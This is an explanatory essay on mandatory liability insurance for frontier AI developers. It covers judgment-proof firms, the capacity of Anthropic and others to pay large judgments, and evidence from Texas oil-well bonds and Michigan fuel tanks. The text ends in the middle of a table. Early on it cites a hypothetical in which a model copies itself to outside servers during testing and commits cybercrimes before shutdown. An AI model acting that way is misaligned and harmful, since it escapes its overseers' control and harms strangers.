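# Liability insurance and mandatory coverage for the risks of advanced AI

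## Why limited assets weaken liability, and what compulsory insurance changes

Liability insurance is a contract under which an insurer pays damages that its policyholder owes to others, up to a policy limit. The premium, or price of the contract, has to cover expected claims, running costs, a charge for the capital the insurer keeps against bad years and a margin for uncertainty. Legislators often require this insurance for dangerous activities. Drivers are a familiar example, and firms that transport hazardous waste frequently have to show either insurance or enough money of their own.

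Some lawyers and insurers want to extend that condition to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Much of the harm they have in mind would fall on strangers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives the example of a model that copies itself to outside servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance business, and so has a commercial interest in the subject.

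The argument for compulsory insurance starts with companies that could do more harm than they can pay for. Its success also depends on whether insurers can tell careful developers from careless ones and charge them differently, and whether insurers can pay for losses that are very large or that hit many policyholders at once.

### A firm that cannot pay for the harm it causes

A company pays for its own safety measures, but it pays for harm to strangers only if a court can force it to. If liability law leads a company to expect to pay for all the harm it does, the company will internalise the risk, which means it will count the cost of that harm when deciding how much care to take and whether to carry on the activity at all. Under strict liability, it pays for harm it causes whether or not it was careless, while under negligence it pays only if it was careless.

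The threat of liability weakens when a company's assets are smaller than the harm it could cause. Take a firm with $2 billion of assets whose work carries a 1% chance each year of an accident that costs other people $20 billion. A safety measure costing $50 million a year would cut that chance to 0.5%. Expected harm (probability times the size of the loss) would fall from $200 million a year to $100 million, so society would gain $100 million for an outlay of $50 million. A firm able to pay the whole $20 billion would buy the measure, because its own expected damages would fall by the same $100 million. The firm with $2 billion can lose no more than its assets, so its expected loss would fall only from $20 million to $10 million, and it has no reason to spend $50 million to save $10 million.

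Such a firm is judgment-proof, meaning that it cannot pay the full damages a court could award. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, was the first to analyse its incentives formally, and Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, gives the model in its simplest form. The firm chooses its level of care, x, to make this sum as small as possible:

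x + p(x) × min(A, H)

Here A is the firm's assets, H is the harm, and p(x) is the probability of an accident, which falls as the firm's spending on care, x, rises. The expected cost to society is x + p(x) × H. Whenever A is smaller than H, the firm takes too little care, and the shortfall grows as A shrinks.

How rich a firm must be before it takes proper care depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, the measure in the example cuts the chance of paying by half a percentage point, so its $50 million cost is worthwhile only for a firm with at least $10 billion in assets. Under negligence, a firm that buys the measure escapes liability altogether if courts treat it as the care they expect. The firm then saves 1% of its assets instead of 0.5%, so the measure is worthwhile for a firm with $5 billion. The firm with $2 billion skips the measure under either rule. Shavell shows more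 generally that negligence induces proper care from some firms that would be careless under strict liability.

Limited assets also distort the decision whether to act at all. Under strict liability, the uninsured firm expects to pay $20 million a year, so it will go ahead with a project that earns it $40 million, even though the project's true yearly cost is $200 million without the measure and $150 million with it. A negligence rule doesn't solve this problem, even for rich firms, because a firm that takes proper care pays nothing towards the $100 million of expected harm that remains.

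Shavell treats care as effort that uses up no money, but a firm's safety budget comes out of the same assets that a court would seize. *Bankruptcy and Care Choice* (Beard, 1990) showed that such a firm may take too much care as well as too little. *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers* (Miceli and Segerson, 2002) explains why. If p is the chance of an accident that would take all the firm's assets, the firm would have lost each dollar it spends on safety anyway with probability p, so the dollar costs it only 1 − p. Limited assets therefore subsidise care, but by no more than the chance of an accident. In the example, the subsidy takes about $250,000 off the $50 million price of the measure. Shavell and Trout both point out that the effect matters little where accidents are rare, which is the situation of a company facing an unlikely catastrophe.

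### What an insurance requirement does

Suppose the law requires the firm to carry cover for the full $20 billion, and the premium equals expected claims, ignoring the insurer's costs and margin. The firm then pays $200 million a year without the measure and $100 million with it. If the insurer observes the measure and sets the premium accordingly, the firm spends $50 million to save $100 million, the same amount that society saves. The firm can pay 1% of $20 billion every year, although it could never pay the full sum. It also bears the whole cost of its activity, $150 million a year including the measure, so it gives up the project that earns $40 million. Trout, citing Kyle Logue's article *Solving the Judgment-Proof Problem* (1993), calls this the canonical case in which an insurance mandate can reduce harm.

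The insurance requirement might cover only part of the harm. If the insurer pays first, up to a limit L, and the firm then pays from its own assets, the measure saves the firm 0.5% of L in premium and 0.5% of the $2 billion it still stands to lose. These savings total $50 million or more only if L is at least $8 billion.

| Limit, paid before the firm's own assets | Yearly saving from the measure if the premium follows care | Yearly saving if the premium ignores care |
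|---|---|---|
| No cover | $10 million | $10 million |
| $4 billion | $30 million | $10 million |
| $8 billion | $50 million | $10 million |
| $18 billion | $100 million | $10 million |
| $20 billion | $100 million | nothing |

These figures do not include the effect of paying the premium, which leaves the firm with slightly less to lose. Including it moves the threshold to about $8.1 billion. A $4 billion requirement would leave the firm as careless as before, but it would raise the yearly cost of the activity from $20 million to about $60 million, enough to stop the $40 million project. A low mandate can therefore discourage some activity that is not worth its risk without making the remaining activity any safer.

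All of this assumes that courts would hold the firm liable. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Liability and Insurance Comments*, made that point to a California working group on frontier AI, whose draft report had suggested that encouraging insurance might lead companies to internalise the harm they cause. If gaps in the law, legal safe harbours, federal pre-emption of state law or weak enforcement let companies escape liability, premiums no longer reflect the risk. In the example, if victims could recover damages after only four accidents in ten, the $50 million measure would lower the premium for full cover by $40 million, and the firm would again refuse to pay for the measure.

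Weil and Arnold compare liability to a carbon price because both make a company pay for the harm it does and let it find the cheapest way to reduce that harm. They prefer liability to a tax on AI risk because they think nobody can measure that risk in advance. That view is in tension with enthusiasm for insurance, since an insurer must price the risk before any harm occurs. Weil and Arnold accept that the difficulty of modelling some AI risks may limit what insurance can do.

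### Why the firm will not buy cover by choice

Without insurance, the careless firm expects to lose $20 million a year. Full cover would cost it $200 million a year. The firm would gain nothing from nine-tenths of that premium, because that share pays for harm that would otherwise fall on the victims.

A small policy also leaves the firm worse off. For $1 billion of cover the firm pays $10 million, which leaves it with $1.99 billion. It still loses all of that if the accident happens, an expected loss of $19.9 million, so the policy raises its expected yearly cost from $20 million to $29.9 million. Shavell makes the same calculation for a person with $10,000 and concludes that a risk-neutral, judgment-proof party buys no cover unless required to, in which case it buys the minimum.

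Dislike of risk can lead a party to buy insurance voluntarily. In the 1986 model, a party that dislikes risk buys no cover if its assets are below a critical level. Above that level it insures in full, provided the insurer can observe its care. But Trout regards firms as typically indifferent to this kind of risk, because their owners can spread their money across many companies. Large firms do buy insurance, and Trout attributes much of this to the services that come with it, such as loss prevention and claims handling. A company's purchase of an ordinary policy is therefore poor evidence that it would choose to insure against a loss ten times its worth.

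### When the premium ignores care

Moral hazard is the weaker incentive to take care when someone else pays for the loss. The right-hand column of the table shows the extreme case, where the firm has full cover and pays the same premium whatever it does, so the measure saves it nothing. Shavell proved more generally in 1986 that compulsory full cover leads to efficient care if insurers can observe care, and to no care if they cannot.

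Partial cover at a flat premium also leaves the firm with less reason to be careful than it had when uninsured, but the reduction is smaller than under full cover and has a different cause. The firm in the example loses everything in an accident whether it has no cover or $18 billion of it, so insurance over that range doesn't reduce its loss. But paying the premium leaves it with less to lose. After spending $180 million on $18 billion of cover, it has $1.82 billion left to protect, so the measure is worth $9.1 million to it instead of $10 million. Shavell calls this premium-related moral hazard, to distinguish it from the usual kind. The effect is slight when the accident is rare.

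Insurers can check some kinds of care much more easily than others. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility worth $200 million that has to carry $1 billion of cover for a nuclear plant. An insurer can easily verify that the utility has installed a safety device, but it has more trouble judging how well the utility trains its operators. If better training would not lower the premium, the utility may decide to save the money, whereas without insurance it would at least have had its own $200 million at risk.

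Insurers have several tools against moral hazard. A deductible makes the policyholder pay the first part of a loss. If the firm in the example had to pay the first $2 billion, with $18 billion of cover above that, all its assets would still be at stake. Individual pricing bases each policyholder's premium on its precautions, which the insurer must inspect to learn whether they exist and work. Conditions in the contract require the policyholder to maintain those precautions. Exclusions remove a type of loss from the policy, leaving the policyholder to bear it. An insurer can also refuse to cover a firm it considers reckless, and where cover is compulsory, a firm that every insurer refuses has to stop work.

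Some of these tools work poorly when the policyholder is judgment-proof. An exclusion leaves the loss with a company that cannot pay it, which restores the original problem for that type of loss. The same happens if an insurer investigates a claim after an accident and refuses to pay because the policyholder broke the terms. The threat of refusal may encourage care beforehand, but if the insurer does refuse, the victims go uncompensated.

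Regulation by insurance is the claim that insurers reduce harm by pricing risk, inspecting policyholders and setting conditions for cover. Trout's test is whether insurers' efforts improve safety more than the cover itself reduces it. Supporters cite insurers that enforced safety codes, paid for safety research or lobbied for stricter rules. Sceptics cite insurers that underpriced risk to win customers, or that steered policyholders towards box-ticking designed to avoid liability. Both sides have real cases, and theory alone cannot settle which outcome to expect in a new industry. Some of the better evidence comes from insurance mandates for small polluters such as oil-well operators.

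### Insurance or a minimum of assets

Instead of requiring insurance, a legislator could require every firm to hold a minimum amount of assets, so that it has enough to lose. Under strict liability, a $10 billion minimum would ensure that every firm still operating bought the measure. But the firm with $2 billion would have to close, however valuable its work, even though it could have afforded the premium for full cover.

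Shavell compares such an asset minimum with the more usual rule, under which a party can meet the requirement with assets, insurance or both. If insurers can observe care, the best version of this mixed rule is always better than the best asset minimum. It allows more of the people whose activity is worth its risk to take part, and it leads those who buy insurance to take more care.

If insurers cannot observe care, either a minimum asset requirement or compulsory insurance may work better, and Shavell constructs an example of each. In the example that favors insurance, care makes no difference. An accident does harm of 100 with a probability of 10%, and the activity is worth 15 to a third of the population and 5 to everyone else. Expected harm is 10, so only the first group should take part. An asset minimum of 50 deters the second group, because a person with 50 at stake expects to lose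 5, but it also excludes everyone with less than 50. Full insurance costs 10, which also deters the second group but admits anyone in the first group who can pay the premium.

In the opposite example, a person with assets of 50 can spend 2.49 on care to cut the probability of harm from 15% to 10%, which saves 2.50 in expected liability. People in that position take care under an asset minimum of 50. An insurance requirement high enough to deter careless people with assets of only 20 also forces the richer group to buy cover, and the premium reduces the assets they have left to lose, so care then costs them more than it saves. The result depends on a difference of 0.01, so it shows that insurance can do worse than an asset minimum but gives no evidence that it often will.

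Shavell's analysis treats the parties as individuals. Firms, however, can borrow against future profits to pay a premium, so compulsory cover does not shut out worthwhile businesses for lack of cash. This strengthens the case for requiring full cover where insurers can observe care. Firms also have customers, who will pay less for a product they know is dangerous, and this already gives the seller a reason to make it safer. Shavell concludes that requirements tend to do more harm than good where the victims are the firm's own customers, so the case for compulsion is strongest where the harm falls on outsiders.

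Care may also reduce the harm from an accident without making one less likely. Kim and Koh (2019), in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, rework Shavell's model on that assumption. Suppose the $50 million measure leaves the yearly probability at 1% but halves the harm to $10 billion. The firm with $2 billion would lose everything in an accident either way, so it gains nothing from the measure. A firm takes no care until its assets reach $15 billion, whereas in Shavell's model care rises gradually with wealth. At $15 billion, a 1% chance of losing everything has an expected cost of $150 million, the same as the measure plus a 1% chance of paying $10 billion. Kim and Koh infer that an asset minimum may have to exceed the harm a careful firm would cause, though in Shavell's model the best minimum is always below the harm.

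Kim and Koh also find that letting parties insure improves on a pure asset minimum whenever a minimum is worth imposing, and that the requirement should be at least as strict when insurance is allowed. This finding relies on an unusual kind of policy, in which the insurer pays a fixed sum after an accident, whatever the harm, so a policyholder that limits the damage keeps the difference. An ordinary liability insurer pays only the damages owed, so the policyholder would have little reason to limit them unless the insurer could observe its precautions and set premiums accordingly. Trout reads the two papers as favouring asset requirements where firms control the probability of an accident and insurance where they control its size. Shavell's own results depend instead on whether the insurer can observe care.

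The two approaches can also work together. *Mandatory Residual Tort Liability Insurance and Compensation Reserves* (Seshimo, 2024) proposes compulsory insurance that pays only after a company has used up all its own assets. This reverses the order of payment in the table, so the company's own money stays at risk however large the policy is. In Seshimo's model, companies respond by raising money from shareholders until their reserves could cover the largest liability they anticipate, and the judgment-proof problem disappears. The firm in the example would need to raise another $18 billion, nine times what it now owns.

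## Whether Anthropic, OpenAI and smaller developers could pay

The firm in that example could not pay for a $20 billion accident. In December 2025, Trout asked whether real AI developers could pay a court judgment of the same size. He chose $20 billion because it is roughly the most that private insurers might cover for a single company. The largest property and liability policies, held by airlines and nuclear operators, cover a few billion dollars each, and a company with several of them might reach $20 billion in total coverage. An AI disaster could cost much less or much more.

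### The $20 billion test in 2025

Trout used figures from around mid-2025. The table shows annualised revenue (the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve), except for the large technology companies and OpenAI, for which it shows revenue for a full year.

| Developer | Finances | Could it pay $20 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon | Net assets and revenue each in the hundreds of billions | Yes |
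| xAI | Revenue of about $100 million, but the backing of Elon Musk and a supercomputer with chips worth about $4 billion, if it owns them | More likely than the other startups |
| OpenAI | Revenue of $3.7 billion and a loss of about $5 billion in 2024 | Perhaps, if investors put in more money |
| Anthropic | Revenue of about $2 billion | Perhaps, if investors put in more money |
| Cohere, Mistral, Imbue | Revenue of about $100 million, about $30 million and under $10 million | Probably not |

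Trout concluded that a shortage of assets was not the industry's main problem. This surprised him, because he and Weil had both argued the opposite in earlier work. He also doubted that Musk or Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, would behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash to cover an accident. His guess about two men is weak evidence, but a sound argument supports it. The judgment-proof model counts only a firm's current assets, but the owners also lose all future profits if the firm goes bankrupt.

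### Anthropic's finances after its share offering

Trout's figures for Anthropic went out of date within a year. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a US company must publish before selling shares to the public, on 26 October 2026 and amended it a week later. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) reports that on 30 September the company held $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments, against $6.2 billion of debt. Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026) reports that in November it sold about 956 million new shares at $83 each, raising $79 billion before fees, and raised another $26 billion from technology companies such as Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The cash, short-term investments and money raised come to about $237 billion before subtracting debt and fees, leaving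 aside whatever Anthropic has earned or spent since September.

A $20 billion judgment would take about 8% of that, so Anthropic now passes Trout's test easily. But it has also signed contracts worth $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing power and related infrastructure, and $69.8 billion of this falls due in the twelve months after September. Third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), or about $68 billion a year at that rate. Revenue can meet most of these bills while customers keep paying, but if a disaster drove customers away, Anthropic would have to pay the bills from the same money that victims were claiming.

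Anthropic's customers could leave quickly. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that five customers bring in about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue and that many customers can cut their spending at any time. Anthropic can cancel some of its own commitments, including a SpaceX contract that it can end with 90 days' notice from 2027, but it must pay for others whether or not it uses the computing power. If revenue stopped for a year and Anthropic cancelled nothing, it would still have about $167 billion, ignoring salaries and other costs, which is eight times the judgment.

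Anthropic would therefore become judgment-proof only for harm in the hundreds of billions of dollars. *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that insurers specialising in AI put the biggest developers' potential liabilities at tens, if not hundreds, of billions of dollars. These insurers have a reason to stress the danger because they sell cover. If they are right about the upper end, private insurance would cover little of the shortfall. Anthropic would be $263 billion short after a $500 billion accident, and $20 billion of cover would reduce this to $243 billion.

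OpenAI is still a private company. It is likely to go public in 2027, according to Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka devi halka arz öncesi güncel finansal tablolarını açıkladı* (2026). Trout's figures for OpenAI are as old as those for Anthropic and almost certainly understate what it could pay now. Outsiders cannot check how much of its money is uncommitted until it publishes comparable accounts. xAI is now part of SpaceX, which raised $85.7 billion in June 2026, according to Moran's *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (2026).

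### The insurance these companies hold

Brokers interviewed for the Hindustan Times article said AI companies have the usual corporate policies, including cyber insurance and general liability insurance, which pays for injuries and property damage. Trout also mentions errors-and-omissions cover, which can pay when a faulty product costs a customer money. Brokers generally expect existing policies to pay for most AI losses so far, such as those from false statements that a chatbot presents as fact.

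Existing insurance may not cover a catastrophe. Trout thinks current policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. The most a policy will pay on one claim is also far below the most it will pay over the whole policy period, and all lawsuits over a single error count as one claim.

OpenAI has struggled to buy enough insurance even for the lawsuits it already faces, according to a 2025 Financial Times report cited in EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI’s Growing Risks?* (2026). The newspaper put OpenAI's cover for new AI risks at up to $300 million, although one of its sources thought the true figure was much lower. Even $300 million is only 1.5% of the sum in Trout's test.

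Some developers have considered self-insurance, which means setting aside investors' money to pay claims. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed setting up a captive, an insurer that it would own. Neither arrangement adds much to what victims could collect, because the money comes from the developer. But a captive can buy reinsurance from outside companies, which would bring in new money.

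Anthropic told investors in its registration statement that its insurance might be insufficient. It warned that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," may have enough capacity or expertise for a catastrophic AI incident (quoted in the National Law Review), and that it might be unable to buy cover for some AI liabilities at a reasonable price, or at all. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses without limit.

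Lawyers draft these warnings partly to protect a company from shareholders, who could sue if it concealed a danger and the harm later occurred. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose many kinds of risk. The passage therefore doesn't show how likely a catastrophe is. Its claim about insurers' capacity is more credible, because people in the insurance business agree with it. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says in the Hindustan Times article that the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it.

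Anthropic's copyright settlement gives some idea of what a developer can pay. In 2025 the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion to end a lawsuit over pirated books, the largest copyright settlement in history. According to Sellers, insurance did not cover the whole sum, and it is unclear how much Anthropic paid from its own funds, according to EconoFact. The settlement equalled 59% of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2025, but only eight days of revenue by the third quarter of 2026.

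A young company could evidently find the money for a settlement of more than a billion dollars while investors still trusted it. A catastrophe might cost a hundred times as much and would frighten those investors, so the settlement is weak evidence that the company could pay for one.

### Why market value overstates what a developer can pay

Anthropic's offer price valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Its shares opened at $111.50 the next day, and Moran puts its value after the debut at about $2 trillion. A $500 billion judgment would be a fraction of either value, but a company can't pay victims with its market value. It would have to raise the money just after the disaster, by selling new shares, borrowing or selling parts of the business.

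Share prices can fall sharply without any disaster. Anthropic's shares rose by about 35% in their first minutes of trading and then fell back to a gain of about 18%. That fall took more than $200 billion off the company's value, about as much as it now holds in cash and short-term investments. Truist, a US bank, studied 32 of the largest share offerings ever and found that more than half of the companies lost at least 50% of their value at some point in the first year, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026). A developer's shares would probably fall further if its own model had just caused a catastrophe.

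Much of a developer's value is also intangible. Trout points out that startups mostly own algorithms, brands and know-how, which are hard to sell when a company fails. Their other main asset is staff, who can leave. California voids clauses that forbid employees to join a competitor, and in November 2023 more than 700 OpenAI employees threatened to quit when the board tried to remove Altman. A developer's most valuable asset might also be the model that did the harm, which few buyers would want.

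Victims may also have to compete with other creditors. In a US bankruptcy, secured creditors have first claim on particular assets, such as the data centre or chips they financed. Injured people usually rank as unsecured creditors and share what remains with suppliers and other lenders. Long contracts for computing power could make that share very small. Suppose a bankrupt developer has $100 billion left for unsecured creditors and owes victims $200 billion, while its suppliers claim $300 billion for broken contracts. Each creditor gets 20 cents on the dollar, so the victims receive $40 billion instead of the $100 billion they would have received without the suppliers' claims. Suppliers that can resell the computing power would have smaller claims, which would leave more for the victims.

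A rich company can protect most of its assets from claims by putting risky work in a subsidiary, because a parent company does not normally have to pay its subsidiary's debts. A technology group could therefore train and release models through a company that owns very little. Trout's conclusion about Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon holds only if a court finds the parent itself liable or the parent chooses to pay. The same applies to SpaceX and the former xAI.

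Market value is more relevant to a developer's incentives. If Anthropic failed, its shareholders would lose the full value of their shares, even though victims could never collect that sum. Shareholders therefore have a reason to avoid any accident that would ruin the company. The judgment-proof problem remains for accidents that would cost more than their shares are worth.

### How BP and PG&E met very large liabilities

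The oil company BP and the Californian utility PG&E both faced liabilities well above $20 billion. BP paid without going bankrupt, but PG&E went bankrupt.

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people and started a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. BP's shares lost about half their value by the end of June, and by 2018 the company put the total cost at about $65 billion before tax. BP could pay because its business was very profitable, earning about $17 billion in 2009, and because it could sell about $38 billion of assets. It also had time to pay, since its $20.8 billion settlement with the US government and five states in 2015 spread payments over up to 18 years. A BP subsidiary had leased the well, but the parent company guaranteed these payments. Insurance contributed very little, because BP relied on a captive insurer with a limit of about $700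 million, around 1% of the total cost.

PG&E's equipment started several large wildfires in 2017 and 2018, including the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people. The company expected to owe more than $30 billion, and it had about $1.4 billion of liability insurance for the Camp Fire. Its shares fell by more than 80% between early November 2018 and mid-January 2019, and it filed for bankruptcy on 29 January. When it emerged from bankruptcy in 2020, it funded a trust for fire victims with $13.5 billion, half of it in PG&E shares, so the victims' compensation partly depended on the company's share price. The trust has paid about 70 cents for each dollar of approved claims.

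Anthropic has far more cash than BP had in 2010, so it could pay a large judgment faster, but it is much less able than BP was to pay over many years out of profits. It made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter of 2026 and had an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Most of its customers could also switch to another provider, which most of PG&E's customers could not do even when PG&E was in bankruptcy.

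### Small and open-weight developers

A small developer could go bankrupt over a far smaller accident, but a modest amount of insurance would greatly increase what it could pay. For a developer with $100 million in assets, a $1 billion policy would raise the amount available to victims from $100 million to $1.1 billion. The same policy would add less than half of 1% to the $237 billion at Anthropic. Trout therefore expects insurers to reliably reduce the judgment-proof problem for smaller frontier developers, but to reduce it only slightly for the largest.

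The premium could be hard to afford. At the 1% yearly risk in the earlier example, $1 billion of cover costs $10 million a year. That is a third of the revenue Trout reports for Mistral, a French developer, and more than the revenue of Imbue, an American one. If investors would not pay the premium, a company would have to close under the requirement, so an insurer that overestimated the risk could shut down useful work.

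Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and needs to run. Anyone can then download the model, change it and use it. The developer cannot withdraw the copies or see what people do with them, and it may earn nothing from their use, so its revenue may not grow with the risk. If someone removes a model's safeguards and causes harm, that person may have no money to compensate the victims, and the developer can argue in court that removing the safeguards caused the harm.

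Meta, which has released several open-weight models, passes Trout's test, but a university group or a few volunteers may have almost no capital. A law that required proof of insurance before release would stop such groups from publishing their models unless somebody else paid the premium. A one-year policy would be inadequate, because copies of the model would remain in use after the policy expired, and the group might no longer exist to renew it.

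## Oil wells and fuel tanks: mandatory cover for small polluters

Like small AI developers, thousands of American oil producers and filling stations could do more harm than they can pay for. For decades, governments have required many of them to show that they have financial cover. Economists can therefore compare what these firms did before and after the rules changed.

Some companies appear to limit their assets deliberately to avoid liability. In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990), Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins studied industries that exposed workers to carcinogens, where a company may face claims decades later. They estimated that attempts to avoid liability raised the number of small corporations in the US economy by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. A large company can hand a hazardous task to a small one, which may have closed by the time anyone falls ill. The estimate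 is indirect, and small firms may have multiplied in hazardous industries for other reasons. *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) describes a similar problem with leaking fuel tanks, where fines do too little to deter small owners because they can declare bankruptcy instead of paying.

### The Texas bond requirement

When an oil well stops producing, its operator is supposed to plug it so that oil, gas and brine cannot leak into groundwater. Plugging costs money and earns none, so an operator with few assets may be better off going out of business and leaving the well to the state. Regulators call these orphan wells.

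A surety bond is a promise by another company, the surety, to pay the state up to a fixed amount if the operator fails to meet its obligations. The surety can then demand repayment from the operator. *What New Mexicos Plugging and Abandonment Bonding Proposal Could Mean for Operators*, a guide by the insurance broker AssuredPartners, points out that this leaves the risk with the operator, unlike an insurance policy. The surety relies on being repaid, so it checks whether an applicant could do so and may ask a financially weak one for collateral. A bond therefore creates less moral hazard than insurance, but a careful firm with little money may struggle to get one.

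The Texas Railroad Commission, which regulates oil and gas, also accepts a letter of credit or a cash deposit. According to McFarland's *RRC Sunset Review Part III*, an operator with one to ten wells must provide $25,000, and the legislature last revised the amounts in 1991. The requirement at first applied to only some operators. In June 2001 the legislature extended it to all of them, starting when each next renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003.

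Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used this timetable to measure the requirement's effect. The commission assigns the renewal months, so firms could not delay the rule by choosing a late one, and firms with early and late months were alike in output and number of leases. Boomhower could therefore compare operators that already needed a bond with similar operators that did not yet need one, in the same month and at the same oil price. The *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"* adds a comparison with Louisiana, which did not change its rules at that time.

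Most Texas operators were tiny. A fifth had revenue below $27,000 a year, and four-fifths had less than about $1.05 million. The smallest were by far the most likely to leave when the rule arrived:

| Size of operator | Left in the year before the rule | Left in the year it took effect | Left in the year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
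| Third fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

After allowing for oil prices, Boomhower estimates that the rule raised the exit rate for all operators by five to seven percentage points, from about 10%. The comparison with Louisiana gives 7.5 points. Some of these firms may just have left a year or two earlier than they would have anyway, which would help explain the low rates in the last column.

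The smallest 80% of operators cut their output by about 5% when the bond requirement began to apply to them. Renewing a licence had no measurable effect on output in other years. Many small operators sold leases instead of buying a bond to keep them. Among the smallest 60%, 15.6% of leases were transferred that year, compared with 9% in a normal year, and the sales clustered in the last months before the deadline. The largest operators transferred leases at their usual rate.

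More firms left the industry after the rule, but they abandoned fewer orphan wells. Departing firms abandoned about 0.025 wells for each lease they had operated, down from about 0.08 before the rule, and the total fell from about 16 wells a month to three. Violations of the rules on water protection and prompt plugging fell by about a quarter across the industry. *Risky business* (American Economic Association, 2019) reports that this fall was concentrated among small drillers, with no meaningful change among large ones. Blowouts, in which a crew loses control of a well, fell by 69% relative to the number of active drilling rigs, or by 51% in the comparison with Louisiana.

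The evidence on orphan wells is the most convincing, because the bond exists to pay for plugging and the fall was abrupt and mainly among small firms. The evidence on violations is less clear, because Boomhower measures the fall from June 2001, nine months before any firm had to comply. Operators may have improved their behavior early because sureties look at an applicant's record. Something else that changed in mid-2001 could also have caused the fall, though the commission's other new rules from that period were mostly procedural. The evidence on blowouts is the weakest. Blowouts are rare, and half of the records lack the permit number that would reliably identify the operator, so Boomhower could not test whether small firms accounted for the fall.

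### Why a $25,000 bond had an effect

Boomhower estimates the full cost of an orphan well to society at about $120,000, so a $25,000 bond for up to ten wells covers very little of the possible harm. In the example of the firm with $2 billion, covering a fifth of the harm did not improve safety. But that firm had only a 1% chance of an accident, while an operator that abandons a well is certain to trigger a claim on the bond.

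Plugging a Texas well cost an average of about $5,600 at the time. An operator that had put up $25,000 in cash and had only one well would save $5,600 by abandoning it but lose up to $25,000, so it would plug the well. If it had ten wells, it would save $56,000 by abandoning them all and still lose no more than $25,000, so it would have a reason to abandon them. The $25,000 bond was also about a year's revenue or more for the smallest operators.

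A bond fixed in dollars covers less of the cost of plugging a well as that cost rises. Plugging now costs between tens and hundreds of thousands of dollars per well, according to the environmental group EDF, which also cites an estimate by the Texas regulator that the potential liability exceeds $15 billion. The Texas Tribune (2025) reports nearly 8,900 orphan wells and more than 150,000 inactive ones in the state. Operators could postpone plugging indefinitely, which also delayed any claim on the bond. Texas passed a law in 2025 to limit these delays, and the commission has to start enforcing the new rules in September 2027.

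### Whether the exits were a gain

A firm that is profitable only because others bear the harm it causes should close, and many of the operators that left seem to fit that description. The small drillers with the worst environmental records left altogether, according to the American Economic Association. Most of the production moved to larger firms with better records, and Boomhower suggests that the high-cost production that disappeared may have done more harm than good.

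At an estimated $120,000 per well, thirteen fewer orphan wells a month would be worth roughly $19 million a year. About $109,000 of the estimate is for contaminated groundwater, and that part depends on uncertain assumptions about how often orphan wells leak and how much people would pay to prevent leaks. The $19 million also excludes any improvement at wells that remained in use.

Some of the firms that closed were probably sound. A surety has to investigate an applicant whether it has one well or a thousand, and for a small operator the fee could exceed the expected cost of plugging. The exit figures cannot show how often sound firms closed for this reason. The loss to the public was limited, because another company could buy the lease and keep pumping.

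### Fuel tanks in Michigan

Texas extended its financial security requirement from some firms to all of them, so its experience shows little about how much the price of cover matters. Evidence on pricing comes from the underground tanks at filling stations, where most leaks happen because the tank or its pipes slowly corrode. Federal rules issued in 1988 required owners to have at least $1 million of cover for each leak, from a private insurer or a state fund.

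Private insurance was scarce and expensive at first, and small businesses protested that the rule would force many stations to close. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana responded by creating funds that paid for clean-up and for damage to other people. Owners typically paid $100 a year for each tank, whatever its condition, and a tax on fuel supplied most of the money. By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax to keep its fund going. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 tank owners there had to find private insurance.

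*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared leaks in the three states before and after the switch. Owners in all three had similar cover throughout, so the comparison separates the effect of private insurance contracts from the effect of being insured. The two systems differed mainly in price, but private insurers could also refuse to cover a station.

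One large insurer's annual premiums ranged from $185 for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. A double-walled tank cost $2,600 to $3,000 more to buy than a single-walled one but saved over $5,300 in premiums across 30 years, after discounting future savings. An owner with three 25-year-old tanks could save about $3,300 by replacing them a year early, while paying for the replacements a year sooner cost about $2,700. Under the Illinois fund, neither decision would have reduced the owner's fees.

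| State | Yearly leaks per 100 facilities, 1990–94 | Yearly leaks per 100 facilities, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
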